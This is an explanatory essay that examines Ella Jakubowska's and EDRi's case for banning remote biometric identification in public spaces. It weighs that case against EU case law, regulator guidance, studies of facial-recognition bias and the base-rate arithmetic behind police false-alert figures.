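# Ella Jakubowska's argument that biometric mass surveillance cannot be made safe

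## What is biometric mass surveillance, and what does Jakubowska want banned?

Biometric data are measurements of a body or behaviour, such as a face, a fingerprint or a gait, that can single out one person. Campaigners use the term "biometric mass surveillance" for using such data to watch people in an untargeted or arbitrarily targeted way. The usual example is a camera that checks every face in a street against a police list. Governments that use the technology describe it as a policing tool that law and guidance can control. Ella Jakubowska, a digital-rights advocate in Brussels, argues that no rules could make it compatible with fundamental rights, so the law should ban it.

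Jakubowska works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 60 civil society organisations. Jakubowska led its advocacy on facial recognition as a senior policy advisor before becoming head of policy, an appointment EDRi (2024) announced in February 2024. The staff list in EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows Jakubowska still in that post in April 2026.

Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) set out the case at length in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*. Jakubowska was lead author, and Diego Naranjo, then EDRi's head of policy, was co-lead. The paper also represents the network's position, since EDRi's launch notice, *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020), presents it as the call of 44 organisations. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition campaign to which EDRi belongs, took the demand to the public. The campaign's *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane* defines biometric mass surveillance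 as any processing of people's biometric data "in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted manner". Under this definition, whether surveillance is "mass" depends less on how many people are scanned than on whether there was a reason to suspect them, so even one camera used for one afternoon can qualify.

### How live facial recognition works

British police forces use live facial recognition openly and in broadly the same way. Officers first compile a watchlist, a set of stored faces to compare with those of passers-by. A camera on a van or a lamppost then films the street. According to Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, the software finds each face in the film, extracts its features and converts them into a numerical representation called a template. It compares the template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold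 set by the police, the system sends an alert. An officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. British Transport Police (2026) promises in its policy that a human will always make that decision.

The software returns only a degree of likeness, so whether it reports a match depends on the threshold, the score at which it issues an alert. According to the British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts, in which the system wrongly reports a passer-by as listed. Raising it has the opposite effects.

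The BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* describes a deployment in Walthamstow, north-east London, for which officers had compiled a watchlist of 16,000 people at about five that morning. For a demonstration, they had added a photograph of the BBC's reporter, whose face scored 0.7, above the threshold of 0.64. The officers' handsets showed the match before the reporter had reached the van or noticed the sign announcing the cameras. Alerts do not always lead to arrests. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria where officers stopped a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions on him, not an arrest warrant.

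These steps are largely undisputed, but people disagree about how the system treats those who never trigger an alert. Police say the system blurs their faces and deletes their biometric data at once. But it has to make a template of every passing face before it can check for a match. Jakubowska and Naranjo hold that even this brief, local analysis counts as processing under EU data protection law.

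### Verification, identification and the word "remote"

Many people let a machine read their face every day, and Jakubowska does not object to most of this. *Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*, an early explainer she wrote as an intern at EDRi, distinguishes between verifying a face, identifying one, and classifying one (guessing that a person is young, for example). EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide she wrote for lawmakers while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, gives a fuller account.

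Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a person against their own stored record. For example, a phone compares the finger on its sensor with a template that never leaves the phone, and the owner can type a PIN instead. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a person with the records of many people to find out who the person is. It needs a database, which somebody else usually controls, and the person only has to be present. The chance of a mistaken match also grows with the size of the database.

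Jakubowska does not object to all identification either. The objection is to remote identification, though the guide acknowledges that "remote" is an awkward word. No set distance marks the boundary, and a good photograph can now capture fingerprints, which once required touch. Jakubowska counts a system as remote if it can scan more than one person and can do so without their knowing. At an airport, for example, a traveller might enrol from home with a laptop, then walk up to a kiosk that recognises the traveller's face and opens the gate. This identification is not remote, because the kiosk scans only the person standing at it. If the airport puts cameras on the ceiling to flag anyone who has not enrolled, the system is remote even though the traveller enrolled in the same way, because it has to scan everybody in the hall.

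Jakubowska therefore argues that it is wrong to describe remote biometric identification (RBI) as one-to-many matching, a claim on which much of the later argument rests. Even when the police are looking for one man, "every single person gets scanned", so the matching is many-to-many. Jakubowska concludes that nobody can aim RBI at a specific individual and that it is inherently mass surveillance.

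The British government's guide describes the same van as looking for people on a police list. Both descriptions are accurate, since the police scan passers-by indiscriminately to find specific people. The two sides disagree about whether the law should focus on the targeted search or the indiscriminate scanning. Redefining the matching as many-to-many makes it clearer that bystanders are involved, but showing how badly a scan followed by instant deletion wrongs them requires a further argument about rights.

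Real-time RBI identifies people while the camera is filming them. Retrospective RBI, which the AI Act calls "post", identifies them later from recorded footage. All police forces in England and Wales use retrospective facial recognition. They run thousands of searches a month, comparing images from CCTV, phones and doorbells with a national store of custody photographs. Jakubowska sees no important difference between the two kinds for human rights, and thinks retrospective use is sometimes worse. Someone with months of footage can reconstruct where a person went and whom they met, which should worry a journalist's source or a patient visiting a clinic.

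The argument that everyone gets scanned is persuasive for the guide's own example, software run over a video of a protest. It is much weaker when a detective takes one suspect's face from a doorbell recording and searches for that face alone. An objection to that search would have to rest on what the database holds and what else the police might do with it.

### What the ban would cover

In 2023, Jakubowska called for a legal ban on all remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, real-time or retrospective, by any actor, with no exceptions. She compares an exception to a hole in a bucket. Publicly accessible spaces include streets, parks, libraries, shopping centres and stadiums, even those that charge for entry. "Any actor" includes councils, supermarkets and universities as well as the police. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, by contrast, restricted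 only live use for law enforcement, and allowed exceptions even to that restriction.

The amendments that EDRi attached to the guide go further than the slogan. They would keep RBI systems off the market if anyone might use them in public spaces, and would extend the prohibition to online spaces. A system would still meet the definition even if its operator put up a warning sign or asked people to enrol in advance. EDRi also asked for separate bans on emotion recognition, automated analysis of behaviour and some kinds of biometric categorisation.

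Jakubowska's proposed ban would still allow phone unlocking, passport gates that check a traveller against the chip in the passport, fingerprint locks on front doors, and kiosks that scan only the person using them. These uses would remain subject to data protection law, and Jakubowska does not consider all of them acceptable. Pupils and employees may not be free to refuse, so even verification can be unacceptable at school or at work. Handheld scanners that police use on migrants are not remote, but they can contribute to racial profiling.

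The ban Jakubowska wanted was different in 2020, when she and Naranjo asked for an end to biometric processing in public spaces wherever it had "the effect or potential effect" of establishing mass surveillance. They avoided naming particular technologies, arguing that technologies adapt, and used "processing" to cover identification, detection and the guessing of emotions. They opposed untargeted processing but left room for "targeted identification checks" under clear laws. For biometric uses without the potential for mass surveillance, they listed what police would have to provide: public criteria for inclusion on a watchlist, reasonable suspicion against the individual, a prior impact assessment, and independent authorisation.

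A police force could read that list and conclude that a well-run van might qualify. The paper rules this out elsewhere, because passers-by are always present in a public space and prevent any targeted use. The 2023 guide in effect turns that remark into a definition. It replaces a test of effects, which someone has to judge for each deployment, with a test of what the equipment can do. The newer test is far easier to enforce. But a system fails it because of what it can do, however its operator uses it, and people who favour safeguards are bound to object.

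### The legal test, and the school gates in Marseille

Jakubowska's case is primarily legal. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, in the official text on EUR-Lex, allows a limit on rights only if it is provided for by law and respects the essence of the right, a core that no aim can justify taking away. The limit must also genuinely serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others, and it must be necessary and proportionate. A limit is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve its aim, and proportionate if the gain justifies the harm to the right.

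Two further laws apply this thinking to biometric data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person. Exceptions include the person's explicit consent and a substantial public interest, grounded in a law that is proportionate and contains safeguards. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police work, and its Article 10 permits such processing only where it is strictly necessary. Consent is not a legal basis under the directive.

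Jakubowska and Naranjo concluded that these laws already make biometric mass surveillance illegal, but argued that a new ban is needed because authorities enforce the rules unevenly and with too little money. In 2023 Jakubowska added that the directive contains no clear prohibition for the police, a somewhat more cautious reading than in 2020.

The 2020 paper applies the test to a small case. In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of face-recognition gates at the Ampère high school in Marseille and at another school in Nice. In *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, a written question to the French interior minister, Mélenchon said about a hundred of the two schools' thousand or so pupils were volunteers. The region wanted to speed up entry, stop people using false identities and keep intruders out.

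Jakubowska and Naranjo accept that aim as legitimate, but they reject the plan because identity badges would achieve it with less intrusion. They also call it disproportionate to build a large biometric programme around minors merely to manage a school entrance. Pupils are hardly free to refuse consent when their school asks for it. They mention a Polish school that used biometrics to hand out lunches, where pupils who opted out had to wait until 600 others had got their food.

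The French authorities had reached much the same view. In October 2019 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, found the gates neither necessary nor proportionate. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020) then annulled the decision to launch the trial. It found that the region had not shown that badge checks, with video surveillance if needed, would be insufficient, and that a signed form did not secure free consent from pupils who were under the school's authority. It also held that the region had no power to start such a trial, because supervising pupils was the responsibility of head teachers.

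The test therefore matters in this case, but the judgment supports less than the 2020 paper claims. The paper says the trial gathered data without justification, but the judges treated the trial as never having run, because the CNIL had not approved it. The paper also says that no safeguards could make such a use lawful, whereas the judges said only that the region had not provided sufficient ones. Having found breaches of the GDPR and of the rules on competence, they saw no need to examine the claimants' other arguments, including one based on the right to private life.

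The gates also do not fit easily within the later definition, though the 2020 paper placed them "firmly within the scope" of its ban. INA's *La CNIL refuse l’installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2019) reports the region's defence that the gates would only verify that pupils were who they claimed to be, as airport gates do. If that was right, the gates resemble the kiosk more than the ceiling cameras, and the 2023 ban on RBI would not obviously cover them. That defence does not apply to the plan to track visitors' movements through the school.

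In Marseille, it was also easy to show that facial recognition was unnecessary, because a school knows its pupils and can give them badges. Police looking for a wanted man in a crowd have no such substitute. *Police use of facial recognition* cites a suspect whom officers had sought for three weeks by traditional methods before he walked past a camera van. Jakubowska and Naranjo maintain that untargeted biometric processing is never the least intrusive option, even for the police. To answer an example like that one, they have to show that the harm to everyone else in the street is very serious.

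## Why does Jakubowska say that scanning public spaces always violates fundamental rights?

Jakubowska and Naranjo object to police scanning a crowd, even when it finds a wanted man, for two reasons. The first is that the harm to everyone else outweighs the benefit. The second is that this harm reaches the core of several rights, so it may not be weighed against any benefit, however many wanted men the cameras find.

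### The argument in five steps

Jakubowska and Naranjo do not number their steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. A system that identifies people at a distance in a public space scans everyone who passes.
2. Almost all of these people have given the police no reason to suspect them.
3. Indiscriminate surveillance of this kind violates the essence of the rights to privacy, dignity, free expression and free association, which the Charter guarantees together with free assembly.
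4. EU law allows no limit on the essence of a right, whatever the aim.
5. Therefore no aim can justify scanning a public space.

Few people would deny that a live camera scans everyone, or that most passers-by are under no suspicion. The Charter protects the essence of rights, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) explains in *Facial recognition technology* (2019) that the first question is whether a measure respects that essence. Whether the measure is necessary and proportionate is considered only if the essence is left intact. Jakubowska's argument therefore depends on whether scanning a street violates the essence of a right.

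The 2020 paper also claims that untargeted biometric processing is never the least intrusive option. This claim is weaker because it concerns necessity and evidence could refute it. A police force might show that it had tried ordinary methods for weeks, or that it had an hour to find a missing child. Jakubowska needs the claim about the essence of fundamental rights to maintain that scanning would still be wrong in such cases. EDRi does not always rely on that claim. Its *Biometric mass surveillance explainer* (2020), published seven months after the paper, argues in terms of necessity and proportionality.

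In *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, a 2023 opinion article, Jakubowska argues against exceptions for the police: "You cannot safeguard the violation of a fundamental human right." Lawyers call any measure that limits a right an interference, and call it a violation only if the law does not justify it. Whether an interference is justified depends partly on its safeguards, so her argument holds only if scanning is a violation in every case. The claim about the essence of fundamental rights has to establish this.

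### What judges have said about the essence of privacy

Jakubowska and Naranjo draw on three European judgments against sweeping uses of personal data. Only one of them found that the essence of a right was at stake.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that the police's "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of biometric data from people who had not been convicted was disproportionate. The judges reached this finding by weighing the interests on both sides, and they warned against allowing modern scientific techniques "at any cost" without carefully balancing their benefits against private life. Under the essence argument, no such balancing is permissible. The case also concerned stored data, whereas the British police say they immediately delete the data of passers-by who do not match.

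*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) is closer to the scanning of public spaces. The Court of Justice of the EU examined a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. It objected that the directive covered everyone "without any differentiation, limitation or exception", and that people were likely to feel under constant surveillance. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that this reasoning applies even more strongly to watching people in public places. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the court found the essence of privacy untouched, because the companies kept only metadata (such as who contacted whom, and when), not the content of messages.

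This is a serious difficulty for the argument. The directive required companies to store data about a vast number of people who were under no suspicion. The judges struck it down as disproportionate, but they did not think it reached the essence of privacy. So surveillance can be indiscriminate and aimed mostly at innocent people without violating that essence, and if scanning public spaces does violate it, some further feature must explain why.

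In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. This is the best precedent Jakubowska and Naranjo have. They extend it to biometric surveillance with the words "similarly" and "undoubtedly", but they do not explain why scanning faces in the street is comparable to accessing the content of emails.

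A scan seems more like metadata, since it can show who was where and when. Jakubowska could reply that a visit to a clinic, a mosque or a demonstration reveals health, religion or politics, and that people can change their phones but not their faces. Those are good reasons to treat the data as sensitive, but phone records can also reveal a call to a clinic, and the court still placed them outside the essence of the right.

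The comparison with *Schrems I* becomes more convincing as a system grows. By 2022 Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition. If a network of that size recorded everyone it recognised, it could give the authorities a continuous account of people's lives, unlike a van that scans one street for an afternoon and deletes the data of those who do not match. Jakubowska and Naranjo's wording reflects this difference, since they say that "constant, real-time surveillance" carried out in a blanket manner violates the essence of rights "per se". The van scans indiscriminately and in real time but not constantly, yet their conclusion still covers it.

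An appeal to dignity might show that scanning always violates rights without any weighing of proportionality, because Article 1 of the Charter declares dignity inviolable. Jakubowska and Naranjo cite the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, for the view that turning people's faces into objects for algorithms infringes dignity in itself. But a passport gate also turns a face into a template, and Jakubowska would allow the gate. The wrong must therefore lie in something else, such as the lack of any choice. Jakubowska and Naranjo describe the violation as using people's characteristics against them in ways that are "not justified or proportionate", which requires the weighing that the appeal to dignity was meant to avoid.

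The paper also quotes FRA as confirming that surveillance may affect people's "capacity to live a dignified life". FRA's sentence begins by saying that this effect depends on the extent to which authorities use live facial recognition, but Jakubowska and Naranjo leave that condition out. With it included, the passage supports an objection to pervasive scanning, but not to every use of scanning.

### Does the term "mass surveillance" settle the question?

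In a 2021 essay for the discussion site about:intel, Jakubowska calls automated facial recognition "by definition an authoritarian mass surveillance tool". She adds that biometric mass surveillance is inherent in any remote use of the technology, and compares it to asbestos, which no set of rules can make harmless. The 2020 paper says that EU law never permits mass surveillance. Together these claims form a short argument: all RBI is mass surveillance, the Charter forbids mass surveillance, so the Charter forbids all RBI.

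Jakubowska's argument uses "mass surveillance" in two senses. When she applies the term to every remote system, it means surveillance that does not single out a suspect, which is true of even one camera used for one afternoon. The judges who condemned mass surveillance were ruling on particular schemes that stored data about huge numbers of people or gave the state access to their messages. Calling the camera "mass surveillance" does not show that it shares the features the judges objected to.

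One passage of the paper comes close to making the claim true by definition. It says that a use of biometrics contributes to mass surveillance if it interferes with privacy "without proper justification". Mass surveillance can then never be justified, but only because a justified use would not count as mass surveillance. A police force could accept this principle and still argue that its own cameras are justified and so are not mass surveillance.

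Jakubowska's broad use of the term "mass surveillance" has official support. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, issued guidelines on police facial recognition in April 2023, and the European Court of Human Rights quotes them at length in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The board says that remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces entails mass surveillance "by its nature" and has no place in a democratic society. It also considers making a biometric template a serious interference even if the police delete the template as soon as it fails to match, which is the best answer to the claim that passers-by lose nothing. EDRi (2022) had submitted its own 2020 assessment to the board during the consultation on these guidelines.

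However, the board's call for a ban is advice to lawmakers, not a ruling on what the Charter already forbids. In its guidelines on how to judge facial recognition in general, the board writes that covering everyone without distinction "intensifies" the interference. This makes the scanning harder to justify, but it might still be justified.

### The perpetual line-up

Jakubowska and Naranjo also argue that scanning a public space is incompatible with the presumption of innocence, because it puts every passer-by in "a perpetual line up" of possible suspects. During the pandemic, Jakubowska warned that biometric mass surveillance would make "emergency states of suspicion" a permanent feature of public life (quoted in Weiss, 2020).

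The appeal to the presumption of innocence is legally weak. Article 48 of the Charter protects people charged with an offence, whom a court must presume innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. A passer-by faces no charge, and even someone arrested after an alert keeps the full presumption at trial. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter*, a coalition appeal published by the free-expression group, states that "research has shown" biometric mass surveillance to infringe the presumption of innocence, among other rights. The research it cites is Jakubowska and Naranjo's paper, which asserts the point without addressing the wording of Article 48.

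The image of the line-up is also not quite right, because in an ordinary line-up only one person is a suspect and the others are there for comparison. Those others have normally agreed to take part, whereas people crossing a square have not agreed to be scanned, so comparing the two shows the lack of consent better than it shows suspicion.

These objections do not answer a more modest complaint. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police must distinguish between people whom they have "serious grounds" to connect with a crime and everybody else. In most police work, suspicion comes before the intrusion. Live facial recognition reverses the order by taking a template from everyone to find out whom to stop. If officers took fingerprints from every passenger leaving a station and destroyed those that did not match, many people would object even if Article 48 did not apply.

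Defenders of the cameras can answer that a face scan delays nobody, and that the law already accepts some checks without suspicion, such as those at airport security. This answer has some force, but the ease of scanning also makes it possible to scan whole crowds. The absence of suspicion therefore counts heavily against the practice, though a court would still have to weigh it against other considerations.

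### Would people stay away?

Jakubowska argues that scanning public spaces violates the rights to free expression and assembly through a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful acts because somebody may be watching. She and Naranjo take this reasoning from the German Constitutional Court's 1983 judgment on a national census.

The court reasoned that people who wonder whether someone is keeping a record of their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. If they assume that the authorities register who attends a meeting, and that this could bring them trouble, they may decide not to go. The court held that this harms more than the individuals, because a free democracy depends on citizens who act and take part by their own choice.

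On this account, the damage comes from uncertainty, so it can occur even if nobody misuses the data. Immediately deleting a biometric template prevents the damage only if the people in the street know about the deletion and believe it happens. However, the judges had lasting records in mind, and they were reasoning about how a sensible person would behave without measuring it.

Later authorities have mostly been cautious about claiming a chilling effect. The European Data Protection Board wrote that secret and systematic processing "may lead to chilling effects", and the Strasbourg court wrote that identifying peaceful protesters "could have" such an effect. FRA states at one point that knowing about the cameras "creates a chilling effect", but does not say how large the effect is. Jakubowska went much further in a 2023 article. She wrote, without naming the research, that scanning everyone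 in a public space is something "which research has proven has a severe chilling effect on democracies".

To prove this, a study would have to show that people changed what they did, and that facial recognition was the reason. Evidence about surveillance of the internet would not be enough, since being watched at home and being scanned in a crowd may affect people differently. The surveys that FRA collected do concern facial recognition, but they measure attitudes:

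| Survey | People asked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU border crossings, 2015 | 1,227 non-EU travellers at seven crossing points | 12% felt very uncomfortable about the use of their facial image, and 26% called providing it humiliating |
| Police trial in Nice, 2018 | 900 respondents | 3% opposed the use of facial recognition |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 | An online sample of the British public | 9% felt completely uncomfortable with police use, and 37% did not feel comfortable with use in supermarkets |

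None of these figures shows whether anyone stayed at home. The border survey concerned travellers who knew an official was taking their picture, not people scanned from a distance. Answers also vary a great deal with the question. Jakubowska and Naranjo cite another FRA result, that more than 80 per cent of Europeans oppose sharing their facial image with authorities, which contrasts sharply with the 3 per cent in Nice.

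The low figures don't refute Jakubowska either. A chilling effect can do serious harm even if it deters only the few who have most to fear, such as activists or migrants without papers, and they will barely show up in a survey of the general public. Calling the effect "proven" requires evidence about how such people behave.

Courts do not always require such evidence. FRA reports that in 2018 a German court ruled that publishing pictures of demonstrations on social media was illegal because of the effect on freedom of association. FRA concludes that facial recognition must meet a higher threshold of necessity and proportionality at demonstrations than elsewhere. A plausible risk of deterrence can therefore help make a practice unlawful. The claim that the deterrence is severe everywhere, including in an ordinary shopping street, needs more support.

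### A protester in Moscow and a protester in Vienna

TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* (August 2026) reports that police across democratic Europe are increasingly trying out face-scanning at political demonstrations. Two cases show how judges and regulators have dealt with facial recognition used against protesters.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of Glukhin's protest on a public Telegram channel and identified him within two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

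Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, since the Russian government neither denied it nor offered another explanation for how quickly the police had identified him. In July 2023 the court unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and free expression. It had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law, which did not limit when or on whom the police could use the technology. It also held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that a minor offence by a peaceful protester fell far short of that.

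The court said it was not deciding whether facial recognition may in general be justified, though some of its language resembles Jakubowska's. It called the use of facial recognition against Glukhin "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society", but that sentence concerns a man exercising his right to free expression. The judges also said that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends to a great extent on modern methods of identification. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, a commentary on the judgment, Cocito (2024) therefore reads the court as treating the technology as highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

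The court also did not decide Jakubowska's central point. It considered only what the police did with Glukhin's data. If the police used live cameras to find him in the underground, they must have scanned a great many other passengers, but the court made no finding about those passengers. ARTICLE 19, which intervened in the case, had called biometric mass surveillance one of the greatest threats to fundamental rights in the digital age. The judges recorded this submission but did not adopt it.

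In the Austrian case, police identified a man retrospectively. They photographed him at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and later compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned about the search only when he asked to see his data. Austria's data protection authority ruled that the search was unlawful. The digital rights group epicenter.works, which brought the man's complaint, reported the decision in July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

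The authority objected to the legal basis. The police had relied on a general provision about comparing identification data. Parliament had written it with fingerprint records in mind, and it contained no rules on facial recognition. The police also pointed to their internal safeguards, but the authority held that safeguards must be in the law itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had raised a similar objection to the police's use of facial recognition on footage from the 2017 G20 summit.

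epicenter.works concludes that every search the Austrian police have made on this basis since 2020 was unlawful. Even if that is right, Austria's parliament could answer the authority's objections by passing a more precise law with safeguards written into it. If facial recognition violated the essence of a right, no such law could help.

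## Would more accurate and less biased facial recognition answer the objection?

Jakubowska and Naranjo did not think better software would answer their objection. They wrote in 2020 that biometric mass surveillance is "problematic" if it is inaccurate, but that "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse". Much of the public criticism of facial recognition, by contrast, would lose its force if the cameras stopped making mistakes and worked equally well on everyone.

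Jakubowska argues that facial recognition makes far more errors with people of colour, especially women, which leads to repeated false identifications and more over-policing. But on this argument, a system that recognised every face equally well would be better at profiling and targeting particular groups, including people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

An objection based on the software's mistakes can stop applying if engineers fix the software. Better software can't answer the second half of Jakubowska's objection, which is to the system doing its job. But that half is incomplete as it stands, because accuracy makes police better at whatever they are trying to do. The Moscow police tracked down Nikolay Glukhin for a peaceful protest, and he would have been better off with a less accurate system. A woman whose stalker is breaching a court order has good reason to want a more accurate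 one. Whether accuracy makes things worse depends on whom the police are looking for, unless scanning a crowd is wrong in itself, which is the claim about the essence of rights again.

Jakubowska and Naranjo also go too far when they write that equal accuracy "will not increase its respect for fundamental rights". Equal accuracy would spare some innocent people from being stopped in the street, which is a gain for their rights even if other objections remain.

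### How the evidence on bias has changed

The 2020 paper cites *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as evidence of unequal errors. Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well three commercial systems guessed gender from photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The highest error rate for any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Jakubowska and Naranjo cite this as evidence about "identifying" people, which Buolamwini and Gebru did not test. Software that is bad at guessing gender can still be good at telling whether two photographs show the same person.

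Better evidence already existed when the 2020 paper was written. In December 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published tests of recognition algorithms by sex, age and race or country of birth. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*, NIST confirmed that some algorithms were significantly less accurate with women and people with darker skin, but urged caution in drawing conclusions from earlier studies such as Buolamwini's. A summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019) adds that NIST could detect no gap in false positives between demographic groups for some highly accurate identification algorithms. So the 2020 paper was right that many systems were biased, but the bias was not inherent in the technology.

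In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, published its test of the software used by the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reports that NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6, where the system falsely matched about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that NPL's Tony Mansfield told MPs the system starts to show a bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds", though he believed the police did not use such settings.

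ID Tech, a trade publication, noted that the test produced one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, and concluded that the higher setting completely eliminates the possibility of bias. That does not follow, because nobody can compare error rates between groups when there are no errors to count. A high threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone, which is valuable, but one group might still face several times the risk of another.

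Results were much worse for searches of stored photographs. NPL also tested the tool British police use to search the Police National Database, and AI Incident Database reproduces the results for a lower setting. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return at least one wrong candidate when the person is not in the database. At that setting, it was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, and 9.9% for Black women specifically.

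The government had known about the bias for some time. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" not to have heard of the bias earlier. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a second report held by the AI Incident Database. Better software can therefore reduce the bias, but the police may prefer a setting that brings it back.

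In Essex the disparity ran the other way. Computer Weekly reports that a University of Cambridge study published in March 2026 found the live system used by Essex Police significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said a Black offender who walked past the cameras was therefore more likely to be caught than a white one. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force paused its deployments. NPL then tested the same algorithm and also found that it identified Black men best, but did not consider the difference statistically significant. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), neither study found that the system falsely identified any group disproportionately, and the force settled on a threshold of 55 on the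 software's own scale.

The Essex result resembles the second half of Jakubowska and Naranjo's claim, since the inequality is in who gets caught, not in who gets wrongly stopped. But better software could remove this kind of inequality too. The supplier told the force that it had already reduced the disparity and was working on further improvements.

### Why the people on the watchlist matter

In June 2026 NIST's Patrick Grother presented newer measurements in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). He says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photographs are good and not too old, but he lists demographics among the caveats. One of his charts shows how often a single algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched photographs of two different men aged 20 to 35. This happened about once in 24,000 comparisons for men born in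 Poland and about once in 1,550 for men born in Ghana, roughly fifteen times as often.

These were one-to-one comparisons of portraits, not a police deployment, but the cause is relevant to both. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives differ between groups even with perfect photographs, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of faces from one group. This can happen when its developers trained it on too few faces from that group. Photographs of two different people from that group are then more likely to score above a fixed threshold.

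The risk of a false alert grows with the size of the watchlist. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f* and the watchlist holds *N* faces. A passer-by who is not on the list avoids a false alert only if none of the *N* comparisons produces a match, so the probability of a false alert is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when *f* is tiny. If *f* is one in 100 million and the list has 10,000 faces, about one passer-by in 10,000 sets off a false alert. NIST says that most search algorithms work this way, though a significant minority do not.

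The chance of a false match depends on who is being compared, which the formula ignores. In Grother's chart, men born in Poland were falsely matched with men born in Ghana at most about once in a million comparisons. A Ghanaian passer-by therefore risks being falsely matched mainly with the West African faces on the watchlist. If police put a disproportionate number of Black people on a watchlist, more Black passers-by will trigger false alerts, even if the algorithm has the same error rate within every group. NIST similarly warns that demographic effects grow if both the database and the people searched include the affected group.

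### How a tiny error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

Police and campaigners often quote very different error rates for the same cameras. The difference comes mainly from the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

Imagine that 100,000 people walk past a camera, that 20 of them are on the watchlist, and that the system detects 90% of those 20. It will produce 18 true alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often it makes a mistake about the other 99,980:

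| False alerts per face scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 18 | about 0.3 | 98% |

With one false alert per 1,000 faces, the police can truthfully report an error rate of 0.1%, and campaigners that about 85% of alerts are wrong. British police guidance requires forces to stay below one false alert per 1,000 faces, so a system could just meet the national standard even though most of its alerts are wrong.

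The figure EDRi cites for the London trials, about 19% correct, comes from a 2019 study of the Met's trials by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex. They analysed 42 alerts and could verify only eight as correct. Officers had dismissed 16 of the 42 as not credible. They tried to stop people in the other 26 cases, lost four of them in the crowd, and found on checking identities that 14 of the remaining 22 were the wrong person. The Met preferred to divide the mistakes by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

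Fussey and Murray's figure fairly measured how reliable alerts were in those trials, but it is badly out of date for the Met's current cameras. The South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020, when the force used the system only a few times, to 0.56% in 2025.

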